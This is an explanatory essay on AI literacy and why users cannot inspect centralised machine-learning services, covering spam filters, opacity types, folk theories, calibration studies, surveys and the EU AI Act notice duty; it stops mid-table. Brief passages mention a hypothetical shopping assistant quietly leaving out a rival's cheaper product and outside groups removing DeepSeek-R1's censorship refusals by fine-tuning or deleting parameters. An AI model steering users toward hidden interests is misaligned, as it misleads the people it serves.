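# Public AI literacy and the centralised ownership of machine learning services: whether users can understand systems they cannot inspect

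## What an AI service is, and three reasons its users cannot see inside

Machine learning is a way of making software in which a computer derives the rules from examples instead of a person writing them. It sorts email, ranks search results, estimates arrival times on maps, picks the next post in a social feed and writes the replies of chatbots. Most people use it as a service, through an app or website connected to a program on a company's computers. The best-known of these services, OpenAI's ChatGPT, had about 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers at the start of December 2026, according to company figures reported in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026). The weekly figure is probably a little higher than the actual number of people, because somebody with several accounts or devices can be counted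 more than once, as OpenAI acknowledges in its own research (Radar Digital, *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*, 2026).

Few users of AI services know how the programs work, and none of them can inspect them. Educators and companies have responded with courses and guides meant to raise what they call AI literacy. How much these can help depends on why people don't understand the systems, and lack of schooling is only one reason.

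### From spam filter to chatbot

A spam filter is the easiest model to examine. Early filters used fixed lists of words. Slides from a meeting of the IETF, the body that sets the internet's technical standards, show a rule to block the word "viagra", a longer one to catch "v1agr@", and an even longer one for senders who put dots between the letters. Because spammers kept adapting, filter makers stopped writing the word rules by hand and had the program extract them from actual mail.

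The extraction is mostly counting. It starts from a pile of emails that people have already sorted into spam and genuine. Lecture slides from the University of San Francisco use the word "stock" to show the sum, which is Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

P(spam | "stock") = P("stock" | spam) × P(spam) ÷ P("stock")

Suppose the pile holds 1,000 emails, 400 of them spam, and "stock" appears in 80 of the spam emails and 12 of the genuine ones. The chance that an email containing "stock" is spam is then 0.2 × 0.4 ÷ 0.092, or about 87 percent.

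A table covering every combination of words in an email quickly becomes too large, because twenty words already make over a million combinations. The usual shortcut is to assume that words appear independently of one another, which requires only an entry or two per word. This assumption is false ("stock" and "jackpot" tend to appear together), but it works well enough to be useful. If "meeting" appears in 4 of the spam emails and 120 of the genuine ones, an email with both "stock" and "meeting" has an estimated 25 percent chance of being spam, so it goes to the inbox.

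That counting is called training. The numbers it produces are the model's weights, and they determine where the next email goes. No programmer chose the figure of 87 percent. When a user clicks "report spam", the filter gains another sorted example and the weights can change.

A chatbot is made by the same kind of process on a vastly larger scale. During training, the model receives a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The training program then adjusts each of the model's billions of weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more likely. It repeats this across an enormous body of text. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its replies.

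John Kelleher's textbook *Deep Learning*, quoted in *Public Constitutional AI* (2024), describes machine learning as "a two-step process: training and inference." Inference means running the finished model on new input, and it is the only step that happens when somebody types a question.

Suppose a user pastes in an email supposedly from a bank and asks whether it is genuine. The app sends the text to the computers of the provider, the company that runs the service. Software there typically adds the provider's own instructions and the earlier part of the conversation before the text, and sometimes pages from the web. The program splits all of this into tokens, converts the tokens into lists of numbers, and runs those through the weights in layers of multiplication and addition. This produces a probability for each possible next token. The program picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats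 the calculation until the reply is complete. Other programs may screen the reply before it is sent back to the user, who sees only the question and the reply. The weights change only if the provider trains the model again, for which it may use the conversation.

Software that a person can install, such as the spam filter SpamProbe, is different. Its developer looked through the database of an early version and found that most of the terms with the worst scores were HTML tags, the formatting codes inside a web-style email. The developer realised that the filter was likely to throw away nicely formatted mail, changed it to ignore the tags, and tested it again on personal email. The new version was slightly less accurate overall but threw away fewer genuine messages. Someone who suspects the same fault in a webmail service can only move messages out of the junk folder and hope that the filter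 improves.

Some chatbots come with weights that anyone may download and run. These open-weight models are partly open to inspection. A person who downloads one can experiment on it and alter it, but the developer may still keep the training data secret.

### Secrecy, illiteracy and scale

Opacity means not being able to see how a system works. In a 2016 paper, Jenna Burrell, a sociologist of technology, argued that people were using the word for three separate things: deliberate secrecy, the technical illiteracy of most of the public, and the scale and character of machine learning itself. This was not obvious at the time, and the philosopher John Danaher admitted in Philosophical Disquisitions' *What's happening inside the black box?* (2016) that he had conflated the three in earlier work. The distinction matters because the three kinds of opacity need different remedies, and one kind may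 have no remedy.

The first reason is secrecy. Danaher's essay in Philosophical Disquisitions gives two motives for it: competitors could copy valuable workings, or people who knew the workings could game them. The second motive applies to a spam filter, because a spammer who could read its word scores would replace "stock" with "meeting". That is a reason to hide the scores from spammers, but SpamProbe can still make its code public because the scores on each machine come from its owner's own mail.

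With a chatbot, the provider can withhold the weights, the training data and the instructions it places ahead of the user's question. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a report on AI's environmental risks, describes companies withholding information about model design and training data on intellectual property grounds. The remedy is disclosure, which a law could compel. *The Tyranny of Data?* (2016) suggests legislation to push decision-makers towards open-source systems, but concedes that corporate and government interests make this kind of opacity hard to remove. Danaher thought it should be the easiest of the three to address, since people created it on purpose and could undo it. Failing that, auditors with no stake in the product could inspect the systems on the public's behalf, much as regulators examine medicines, though users still could not see inside them.

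Even if a provider published everything, most people still would not understand the system, because they cannot read code. Burrell calls this technical illiteracy. The proposed remedies are educational. Philosophical Disquisitions proposes teaching programming in schools and having specialist journalists explain these systems to everyone else. *The Tyranny of Data?* proposes courses in computational thinking and independent experts to advise people affected by automated decisions.

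After a short lesson, a person who can see a spam filter's table of word scores can work out why the stockbroker's newsletter disappeared. A short lesson on chatbots can explain that the program produces likely text, that it was given instructions the user never saw, and that its training data had gaps, but it will not explain why the chatbot called this particular email from the bank a fake.

The obstacle there is Burrell's third form of opacity. *Data over dialogue* (2025), a chapter on AI in medicine, calls it "cognitive mismatch" and quotes Burrell on the gap between mathematical optimisation over very many variables and "the demands of human-scale reasoning". Each weight in the spam filter is attached to a word, so a reader can go down the list and object to an entry. The weights in a language model have no such labels, and billions of them act together to produce a reply, so printing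 them all out would not help anyone understand it.

*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) objects to the word "illiteracy" because some people are competent to understand how a model functions but still cannot go through the whole of it, as it has too many connections and weights. The provider's engineers have the same problem. They can learn more than users can, because they hold the weights and can run experiments that explain parts of the model's behaviour. But their knowledge is still partial, and a disclosure law cannot make the company publish an explanation that it does not have.

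So neither disclosure nor education removes the third form, though both can help people work around it. The remaining option is to build simpler models. *The Tyranny of Data?* recommends models that people can interpret, and accepts that they may be less accurate. SpamProbe's developer made a small trade of this kind, giving up a little accuracy for fewer lost messages and a list of actual words to read. That trade is reasonable for a spam filter or a credit score, but nobody has a chatbot simple enough to read in that way.

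A service can be opaque in all three ways at once, which makes any one remedy look weaker than it is. If a law forced a provider to publish a chatbot's weights, ordinary users would notice no difference. But outside researchers could begin experiments that only the provider can run today, and users might eventually hear what they found.

Later papers have revised Burrell's classification. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) keeps the principle that different kinds of opacity need different remedies and applies it to the bodies that govern AI. It identifies six kinds, including opacity that arises when the system under supervision behaves strategically. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) divides opacity into three kinds. "Shallow" opacity depends on who holds power, and "standard" opacity comes from the method of processing. "Deep" opacity concerns what the data contain, including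 what new methods or additional data might one day reveal. Deep opacity is a real addition to Burrell's account because it implies that a company collecting data may not know what it has collected. But the scheme has no separate category for what users don't know, so Burrell's version is still more useful for asking what education can achieve.

### What counts as AI literacy

The usual starting point for a definition of AI literacy is *What is AI Literacy?* (Long and Magerko, 2020), a conference paper by two researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology. It defines AI literacy as a set of competencies that let people evaluate AI critically, communicate and collaborate with it, and use it as a tool "online, at home, and in the workplace". Guidry, who surveyed the most-cited work on the subject for California State University, calls it the first major recent paper.

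Long and Magerko's 17 competencies are conceptual and do not include programming. The first is telling which products use AI and which do not. Others cover what AI is good and bad at, the role of human decisions in building it, and the fact that computers often learn from data, "including one's own data". Long and Magerko treat ordinary digital skills as a prerequisite, because people need to be able to use a computer, but they argue that most people who deal with AI in daily life will never need to program it, and that a coding requirement would put many of them off.

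Long and Magerko compiled the list by reviewing 150 documents, from university syllabuses to opinion polls, and keeping the ideas that several sources supported. Their first search had found only 18 papers and 8 projects on teaching AI to people without a technical background. The list is a sensible account of what experts in 2020 thought the public should know, but it includes no evidence that people who know these things are better off.

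Half of Long and Magerko's paper on AI literacy is about designers, though people who quote its definition tend to leave this out. Long and Magerko blame public misunderstanding on black-box products as well as missing knowledge, and they ask developers to drop hidden functions, share their data sources and document what they build. They never expected education to deal with the kind of opacity that Burrell attributes to secrecy.

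### The concern, and a first reply

The case for worrying begins with the fact that hardly anyone decides to take up machine learning. It arrives inside products that people already use for something else. The data scientist Stephanie Kirmer, in *Machine Learning’s Public Perception Problem*, gives personalised search results and predictive alerts from apps as examples of models at work without the user realising it. When people do notice, as with a chatbot, the thing comes dressed as a conversation, and they fall back on what they know about talking to humans. Kirmer describes a doctor on a podcast who remarked that AI seemed to have got worse at maths, as if there were only one AI. (Her own correction, that language models are no good at calculation, has since gone out of date. The facts that a literate user needs will not hold still.)

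Providers benefit from all this use. Onur Alp Soner, who runs the analytics company Countly, argues in SiliconANGLE's *AI, user data and the asymmetry of understanding* (2026) that people hand over their chats, clicks or location to get something done, while the company may see training data, personalisation signals and future products. eWEEK's *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge* describes a loop in which more users bring more data, the data makes the models better, and better models bring in more users. Outsiders also come to depend on whoever built an opaque system, because they cannot interpret or modify it themselves. According to *Expert Assessment*, this dependence strengthens companies that were already dominant.

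Some links in that chain are better supported than others. Long and Magerko cite several studies in which users failed to recognise AI on common platforms. There is much less evidence for the loop. eWEEK presents it alongside growth figures for ChatGPT, but growth alone does not show that users' data improved the model. Soner's piece is an opinion article, and he sells analytics software.

One objection to this worry is that people safely use many things they don't understand. Kirmer grants this even while calling for public education, since asking everyone to learn backpropagation, the procedure that works out how to adjust a model's weights in training, would be like asking computer users to study microchips. Patients take pills without knowing their chemistry, and people ride lifts without knowing how they work. In SiliconANGLE, Soner similarly doubts that individuals can realistically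 work out from privacy notices what happens to their data, and would put most of the duty on the companies.

It is a good reply, and it shows that users do not all need to learn some engineering. But people can safely take pills they don't understand because someone other than the manufacturer has examined them, and Burrell's first form of opacity keeps outsiders from examining an AI service. The microchip comparison has a different weakness. A broken chip usually stops the computer, so its owner finds out, but an AI service can fail without the user noticing. In Kirmer's own example, a lawyer took the citations for a court brief from ChatGPT, and the cases did not exist, although the citations looked real. Understanding backpropagation would not have helped the lawyer, who needed to know that the program can invent convincing citations and that somebody had to look the cases up.

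## What it means to understand a system from outside

The lawyer with the invented citations needed to know only one fact about chatbots in general. Someone who pastes a medical letter into a chatbot may want to know who else will read it, and someone whose loan application a computer rejected wants to know where to complain. People call all of this "understanding AI", so those who disagree about whether the public understands AI may mean different things by it.

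### Four things a user might know

A user can learn how machine learning systems work in general without inspecting a particular service. Textbooks and published research explain, for example, that a chatbot produces likely text from patterns in its training data, and this explanation fits most products.

Users do not strictly need to inspect a particular service to know when it will be right. Anyone can score a weather forecaster by recording the forecasts and comparing them with the actual weather. A chatbot is harder to score because it answers questions on any subject, often for people who have no way to check the answers.

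Users find it almost impossible to learn what a service does with their data, and on whose behalf, just by using it. A reply looks the same whether the provider deletes the conversation or keeps it to train the next model. Even access to the model's weights would not tell them, because the weights do not contain the provider's retention policy or its contracts with advertisers. Those are in the provider's records, so users depend on the provider to disclose them or on an auditor with the power to demand them.

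Users seem to know least about failures that begin with how a system is developed. For *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) gave 960 Americans short scenarios about an imaginary chatbot, based on reported incidents. In one, a bored user asks for fun places nearby and gets an address along with a real person's name, email address and phone number. Participants widely knew about failures visible in the output, such as hallucinations, the false statements that chatbots make up, but often did not know about those that begin earlier, with a developer's choices about what data to collect and how to release the product. Li and colleagues conclude that people can be good at using these tools and still be unaware of harmful ways companies develop them.

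Finally, a user might know how to challenge a result, which sometimes takes no technical knowledge. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) cites Moffatt v. Air Canada, in which a tribunal held the airline liable for false information from its chatbot and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was separately responsible. A customer in that position needs a record of what the chatbot wrote and a copy of the airline's actual rules. The person who was refused a loan is worse off, because there is no published right answer to compare the decision with. That person needs the lender's reasons, and perhaps its decisions on similar applicants. Someone has to look inside the lender's system to get these, but it need not be the applicant.

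A person can have any one of these kinds of knowledge without the others, so a remedy can be judged by which kinds it provides. For example, a course on how training works may not make someone better at spotting false answers, and a provider can publish its whole data policy without giving anyone a way to appeal.

### Whether it is enough to predict what a system will do

People know most of the things they rely on only from outside. A driver cannot describe the engine's control software but knows roughly how far the car travels before it stops. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. Most of us know which friend to ask about money and which to ask about plumbing, without knowing how their brains work. On this view, people understand a chatbot sufficiently if they can predict its behaviour well enough to use it safely.

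Nathan Wood and Andrew Rebera defend a version of this in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, using mostly military examples. They argue that people with well-developed judgment can use an opaque system responsibly if they have minimal knowledge of what it does. In one example, a security system flags an unarmed person as a threat. A guard reviews the footage, sees no weapon and does nothing. The guard can make this decision without knowing why the system made the mistake.

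In *Transparency is Surveillance*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen gives a reason to be wary of demanding explanations. We need experts because they understand things that the rest of us don't. If they may act only on reasons the public can follow, they can't use much of that understanding. Nguyen is writing about human experts, but requiring every model to be simple enough for every user to follow would make models less useful in a similar way.

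The guard's case is convincing because the guard can check the answer by eye. Someone who asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together has no footage to review, and has to rely on how the chatbot has done before. For that, it has to be the same chatbot. A pill bought in June has the same ingredients as one bought in March, but a provider can retrain its model between the two dates, or change the hidden instructions or the search tool, and keep the product's name. Wood and Rebera concede that when developers retrain a system every few weeks or months, a new version may replace the old one before anybody has finished reviewing it. (Cars now receive software updates too, so drivers are beginning to have the same problem.)

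Being able to predict a system also doesn't show users whose interests it serves. A shopper may correctly predict that an assistant will recommend decent headphones and never find out that it leaves out a cheaper pair from a rival seller. Friends can give self-serving advice too, but they risk losing the friendship, and they don't give the same advice to millions of other people that day.

People who take pills trust the outside examiner who checks them, but that kind of trust is scarce for AI. A Pew survey of 5,119 American adults, described in The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026), found that 67 percent do not trust the government to regulate AI and 59 percent distrust the companies. In a CNN poll reported by Good Morning America, 69 percent trusted AI developers only "a little" or "not at all". These polls measure trust, and people can distrust a good regulator.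 But an inspector whom the public does not believe cannot give users the confidence that pill-takers have. *Transparent to whom?*, a 2018 article on public and private algorithms, adds that opening up a system achieves nothing by itself, because holding an algorithm to account requires an audience able to criticise it.

Being able to predict how a system will behave is enough for some purposes. A user who asks a chatbot to tidy up a paragraph can read the result and decide whether to keep it. Prediction is not enough when the user cannot check the answer or has reason to ask who profits from it.

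### From folk theories of the news feed to six misconceptions

People who cannot see inside a system still form a picture of it, which psychologists call a mental model, and use it to predict what the system will do. An informal explanation of this kind is also called a folk theory. Researchers were collecting folk theories of social media well before chatbots became popular.

Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois, all but one of whom used the site every day. Yet 25 of the 40 wrongly believed that Facebook's News Feed contained every post from their friends. When they missed a post, they blamed themselves for scrolling too fast or visiting too rarely, or assumed that the friend had chosen to exclude them. The researchers then showed participants everything their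 friends had posted alongside what the feed had displayed.

Many participants were surprised and angry at first, but by the end of the session most were content with their feeds. In a follow-up two to six months later, most were about as satisfied as before, though they used the site more actively and felt more in control of it. This result can support either side, because not knowing about the filter had not spoiled Facebook for these people, but it had given some of them a false idea of their friendships that years of daily use had not corrected.

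Of the fifteen users who knew about the filter, twelve had worked it out for themselves after noticing that they saw far more from some friends than from others. They had found the filter by comparing its outputs, without access to its inner workings.

Bucher (2016) used the term "algorithmic imaginary" for the ways people imagine the Facebook algorithm and how it makes them feel. By 2018 Facebook's filter was better known, but in a Pew survey reported by Meyer (2018), 53 percent of American adults on Facebook said they did not understand well why some posts appeared in their feed and others did not.

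People have also formed folk theories about chatbots. *How do people think AI works?*, by the education researcher Punya Mishra (2026), discusses a survey that asked what AI does when it answers a prompt. Only 28 percent correctly answered that it guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned. Forty-five percent thought it looks up the exact answer in a database, 21 percent thought it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6 percent thought a human in the background writes the replies. Regular users did no better, with 27 percent answering correctly.

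The belief that chatbots look up their answers in a database is dangerous, because people who hold it have little reason to doubt those answers. But the survey's question about this is cruder than it seems. Many chatbots now search the web before they reply, so a person who says that the program looks things up may be describing what they saw on the screen. Lin, a psychologist at Yonsei University in Seoul, also considers it a misconception to treat next-word prediction as a complete explanation of how these systems work.

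Lin's taxonomy contains six misconceptions. Each is partly true, and two of them come as pairs of opposites.

| Misconception | What is true in it | What it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A language model just predicts the next word, like autocomplete or a parrot | Its training begins with predicting the next token | Fine-tuning changes what it produces, and tools such as search change what the whole service can do |
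| It gives the average of the internet | Training favours common patterns | The model also learns rare ones, and bland replies usually come from the provider's settings |
| It just memorises its training data | It can reproduce some passages word for word | Most of its output recombines patterns from many sources |
| It remembers everything about me, or it remembers nothing | The weights stay fixed during a chat, and the model can work with only so much text at once | The product may store logs and profiles separately and feed them back in |
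| Fine-tuning is a removable safety filter on a neutral core | Some services do add separate filters | Fine-tuning alters the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, and the model was never neutral |
| It thinks like a human, or it understands nothing | It can do many tasks well without a human-like mind | Skill at a task is no proof of beliefs or feelings, and the lack of a human mind does not make the skill unreal |

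The misconception about memory matters most for privacy, because "memory" refers to three different things. Some information is in the weights, which retain the training data in a compressed and imperfect form. Some is in the conversation, and the model can use it only while it fits within the limited amount of text it can process. The rest is in the company's files, such as logs, user profiles and documents, and the software may copy pieces of these into a later conversation. A user who finds that yesterday's question is not available in a new chat still does not know whether it is in the logs. Lin suggests asking where a product stores information and how it reuses it, but users usually cannot find this out for themselves.

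The taxonomy analyses concepts and does not measure how many people hold each belief or whether correcting one helps them. When two beliefs are opposites, a teacher who corrects one may encourage the other. Someone who hears that a chatbot is only autocomplete may stop imagining a person inside it but start underestimating what it can do.

A person's mental model matters most when something goes wrong. *How students (really) use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which experienced users took nonsensical replies for errors and carried on, while novices thought the model was acting of its own accord and became uneasy about AI in general. Ammari and colleagues also analysed 10,536 messages that 36 undergraduates had exchanged with ChatGPT up to January 2024. An apology from ChatGPT was the strongest predictor that a student would use it more the following week, ahead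 of any type of completed task. The sample is small and the finding is only a correlation. But because a chatbot's apology is just more generated text, it does not suggest that the chatbot will take more care, as a colleague's apology might.

### Knowing which answers to trust

Calibration is the match between how often a person expects a system to be right and how often it is right. Suppose a user asks a chatbot 50 history questions and 50 sums, and expects 45 correct answers in each subject. The chatbot gets 48 of the history questions and 30 of the sums right. (The numbers are invented, and the leading chatbots are now much better at sums.) Overall, the user expected 90 percent and got 78, a gap of 12 points, but this average combines two mistakes in opposite directions. The user trusted the history answers 6 points too little, which leads to some unnecessary checking, and the sums 30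 points too much, so 20 sums were wrong instead of the expected five.

Researchers usually measure this with the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (size of group ÷ total answers) × |average confidence − accuracy|

The calculation groups answers by how confident the person was, finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. The user in the example was 90 percent confident about every answer, so all 100 answers go into one group and the error is 0.12. Grouping them by subject instead gives an error of 0.5 × 0.06 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.18. A person who is equally sure of everything can therefore look better calibrated than they are.

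Suppose the user learns from this and expects 96 percent of history answers and 60 percent of sums to be right. The calibration error falls to zero under either grouping, but the user still cannot tell which 20 of the 50 sums are wrong. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) calls the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones discrimination, and separates it from knowing the average error rate. The usual measure, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Perfect discrimination scores 1. Guessing scores 0.5, and so does the user who trusted every answer equally. The user who has learned the difference between the subjects scores about 0.76, even without being able to tell right sums from wrong ones.

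Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well 301 people could judge a chatbot's overall accuracy and tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Participants read questions with the chatbot's answers and explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all of which are now old. On the multiple-choice questions, people clearly overestimated the models' accuracy and were barely better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones (AUC of about 0.59 to 0.60). Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors.

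The study by Steyvers and colleagues may overstate how overconfident users are in ordinary use. It deliberately chose questions across the whole range of the models' certainty, so the set contained more doubtful answers than people would normally meet, and the models got only 50 to 63 percent right. As models improve, the assumption that nearly every answer is correct becomes more accurate, even if users learn nothing. Users' poor ability to tell right answers from wrong ones is more worrying, because a more accurate model does not help them spot the errors that remain.

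People misjudge chatbots partly because they judge them as they would judge a person. If a colleague can do university physics, we assume they can add. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this inference the "human generalization function" and collected 18,972 examples of it. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. For most random pairs of questions, nobody changed their estimate. When people did revise, they followed patterns that a small language model could learn to predict. A wrong answer was more likely to change their expectations than a right one.

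Those patterns do not always hold for the machine. Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, correctly worked out an economic quantity but then failed at basic arithmetic. It also tracked which player was in which position in a football puzzle, then failed a puzzle with almost the same wording. In both cases, seeing the right answer made people more confident that the model would correctly answer the question it went on to get wrong.

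Vafa and colleagues use some simple mathematics to show how a better model can give a worse result. What matters to a user is accuracy on the questions that the user actually chooses to ask:

performance = Σ h(x | f) × t(x, f(x))

If one model can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the easier single-variable kind, the second is at least as good on every question. But a user who sees the second model do hard calculus may trust it with all of mathematics. If that user's questions are divided equally among the three subjects, a third of the answers will be wrong. A user of the first model who asks only arithmetic questions will get correct answers to all of them.

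The researchers found some sign of this effect in the eight models they tested. GPT-4 matched people's expectations best of the eight, with a score of 0.569, when users would rely on a model at more than 50 percent confidence. It matched them worst, with 0.379, when users would insist on 99 percent. The reversal is small, since the best score at 99 percent was only 0.392. This part of the study also used predictions of people's beliefs instead of their actual beliefs. The mathematical point does not depend on those scores or on the age of the models.

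A change of procedure can partly make up for users' inability to inspect a model. Lin compares two trials in which doctors diagnosed cases with the help of AI. In the first, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 points higher than doctors without it, a difference that could have been due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. In the second trial, the doctor and the AI assessed each case independently, and the AI then wrote a synthesis of the two opinions. The doctors' accuracy rose to between 82 and 85 percent, compared with 75 percent for doctors using conventional resources.

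### What people with full access can see

In *Seeing without knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford set out ten limits of transparency as an ideal and argued against the assumption that users would do better if they could inspect a system. Their central objection is that seeing the parts of a system is different from understanding how it behaves. When Google's photo app labelled Black people as gorillas, the engineers had complete access to the system and still could not say precisely where the problem arose. Published code and data would also show the system at only one moment, and a company can release so much material that nobody finds the important part.

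Ananny and Crawford prefer to look across a system, at the people, data and institutions that together make it work, rather than inside it. This approach suits questions about who benefits, which reading the code can't answer. Inspection can still be useful, and they accept that holding a system to account may require access to its code, but they object when people treat that access as enough.

Much research has gone into interpretability, the attempt to work out from a model's weights and internal activity why it produces what it does. This requires the weights, which in practice usually only the owner has. Outsiders can try it on DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with open weights. On subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests, the official app refuses to answer or gives the party line. According to Lin, independent groups have reduced the refusals by fine-tuning the model on factual answers,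 or by finding and removing the parameters most closely associated with censorship, while preserving most of its other abilities. This showed that some of the censorship is in the weights and some is in filters that the app adds afterwards. App users see the same refusal either way, and with a closed model outsiders cannot separate the two.

Access also makes it easier to tell when a model is likely to be wrong. Steyvers and colleagues used companies' programming interfaces to read the probabilities behind a model's answers, which an ordinary chat window does not show. The probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with AUC scores of about 0.75 to 0.78, far better than people who read the model's explanations. People's estimates also improved when the wording of an explanation matched the model's confidence, so that a doubtful answer began with "I am not sure". However, the researchers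 tested this by selecting from responses they had already collected, and participants' own answers to the questions did not become more accurate. Even so, providers could give users useful information about a model's confidence without publishing its weights.

A model's confidence would give users only a partial warning of errors. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* reports an average score of 0.79 for one of the stronger methods of detecting errors, across 30 combinations of model and task. It also considers a case in which a model is wrong 25 percent of the time and its confidence is well calibrated. To cut its error rate to 5 percent by withholding doubtful answers, the model would have to discard more than half of its correct ones.

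## Finding where AI is in everyday tools and who runs it

People cannot judge an AI service until they notice it. A practical way to start is to list which features of one person's phone and accounts use an AI model, and which company runs each one.

### Taking stock of one phone

The newest AI features are the easiest to find because companies advertise them. Chatbots and writing tools usually have a brand name, such as Gemini or Copilot, and many apps put a small star or sparkle on a button that generates text. Companies seldom label older machine learning, such as a keyboard's next-word suggestions, except with words like "smart", "suggested" or "for you". They can also put "AI" on a feature that follows a few fixed rules, so the label is weak evidence that a feature uses machine learning.

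Settings are a better place to look. Searching the phone's settings, and then those of each large account, for "AI", "smart", "suggestions" and "personalisation" often turns up features the owner has never opened. A missing switch doesn't mean that AI is absent, because few companies offer one for ranking or fraud checks. Release notes, the short texts that come with an app update, can show when a feature arrived, though many contain only "bug fixes and performance improvements". The privacy notice is the most likely of these documents to name an outside company. Useful search terms there include "machine learning", "automated" and "service providers".

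A service's behaviour also gives clues. If two people get different results for the same search, the service is probably personalising them. In the study by Eslami and colleagues, most of the Facebook users who had discovered the News Feed filter did so by noticing this kind of difference.

Some models leave no trace on the phone. A bank screens payments for fraud on its own computers, and an employer may sort job applications the same way. The list will therefore be incomplete and will go out of date with the next round of updates.

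### How many people know

The most quoted figure on this subject is that 64 percent of Americans use AI without realising it. Gallup (2025) surveyed 3,975 US adults between 26 November and 4 December 2024 with Telescope, an organisation that invests in AI. Thirty-six percent said they had used an AI-enabled product in the past week, while 99 percent reported using at least one of six common products that contain AI. The products included social media and, according to beSpacific's summary, *Americans Use AI in Everyday Products Without Realizing It*, navigation apps, virtual assistants, weather apps, streaming and shopping.

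The 64 percent is the remainder after subtracting the 36 percent who said they had used AI-enabled products. Semafor reports that the surveyors asked people whether they had used such products and, separately, which products they had used. That is different from asking whether they knew that their map app contained AI. Yet the first sentence of Gallup's release describes almost two-thirds of Americans as "unaware", and others have repeated this interpretation. Brookings' *How are Americans using AI?* describes the 36 percent as people who "realize that these products use AI". Tech Brew's *Many Americans may not be aware they’re using AI* (2025) mistakenly gives 64 percent as the share who reported using AI-enabled products.

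The inference is reasonable as a rough guide, but it can be wrong in either direction. Tech Brew quotes the survey's definition of AI as "computer systems able to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence". Someone who knows how a weather app makes its forecasts could still decide that it does not meet this definition, and would count towards the 64 percent despite understanding the app. Someone else may have answered yes because of ChatGPT, without knowing that their map app uses machine learning, and would count among the 36 percent who supposedly realise. Gallup found that most people do not apply the word "AI" to much of what Gallup calls AI, but it is still unknown how many of them would be surprised to learn what is in their phones.

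In early 2023, Pew Research Center's *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities* reported that half or more of Americans were aware of common uses of AI, but that fewer could identify its role in all six of its quiz examples. The quiz probably overstates people's awareness, since it is easier to recognise AI in a question about AI than to notice it unprompted while looking for a film to watch.

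General awareness of AI has risen a great deal since then. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results of the Pew survey of 5,119 adults that also measured trust in AI companies. In February 2026, 96 percent of adults knew at least a little about AI. About half had heard a lot about it, up from 26 percent in 2022. Asked which technology first came to mind, about three in ten named chatbots and only 3 or 4 percent named search engines. Nearly four in ten thought they interacted with AI at least several times a day, but about a third thought they did so less than several times a week. If Gallup's count of products is roughly right, almost all of that third are either mistaken or using a narrower meaning of "AI".

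Gottfried and colleagues also asked about the AI summaries that now appear above search results. Six in ten adults said they read them, three in ten said they did not, and one in ten were not sure. Google labels its summaries "AI Overview", so some people apparently miss a label even when there is one.

### What the European notice covers

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how to comply. The guidelines are not binding, but a large company that breaks Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

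The part of Article 50 that matters most to ordinary users covers systems that interact with people directly. The company behind a chatbot, a voice assistant or an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks such as making bookings) must design it so that people learn they are dealing with a machine, at the latest when the interaction starts. A line reading "You are interacting with an AI system" is usually enough, but a sentence in the terms and conditions, a vague word like "assistant" or a general statement that a website's services use AI is not. Companies may omit the notice where the AI is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The Commission would limit this exception to cases with "almost no doubt left", and it does not accept the public's general familiarity with chatbots as a reason to omit the notice.

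Other parts of the article require machine-readable marks in AI-generated content and visible labels on deepfakes and on some text about matters of public interest. Ordinary marketing copy that a company drafts with AI generally needs no label, as emailexpert's *Brussels publishes AI Act transparency guidelines* (2026) points out, but an email an AI agent sends to a person should have a notice at the top.

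The EU caused some confusion about the dates by amending the AI Act only days before Article 50 took effect. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) became law in July and postponed the rules for high-risk systems, to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others, though many people thought it had delayed the whole Act. The duty to notify people kept its original date, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendments. Under Article 50, only providers of generative systems already on the market before 2 August got extra time, until 2 December 2026, to add the machine-readable marks.

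The larger limit is what counts as interaction. The Commission excludes recommender systems, spam filters, translation and transcription tools, autocomplete, search that only retrieves existing pages, and route planners that answer a single request. Of the products in Gallup's survey, only virtual assistants clearly need a notice. The table applies the guidelines to features a typical phone might have.

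| Feature | What the model does | Where a user may find a sign | Does the EU notice duty apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | Sorts incoming mail | The junk folder | No |
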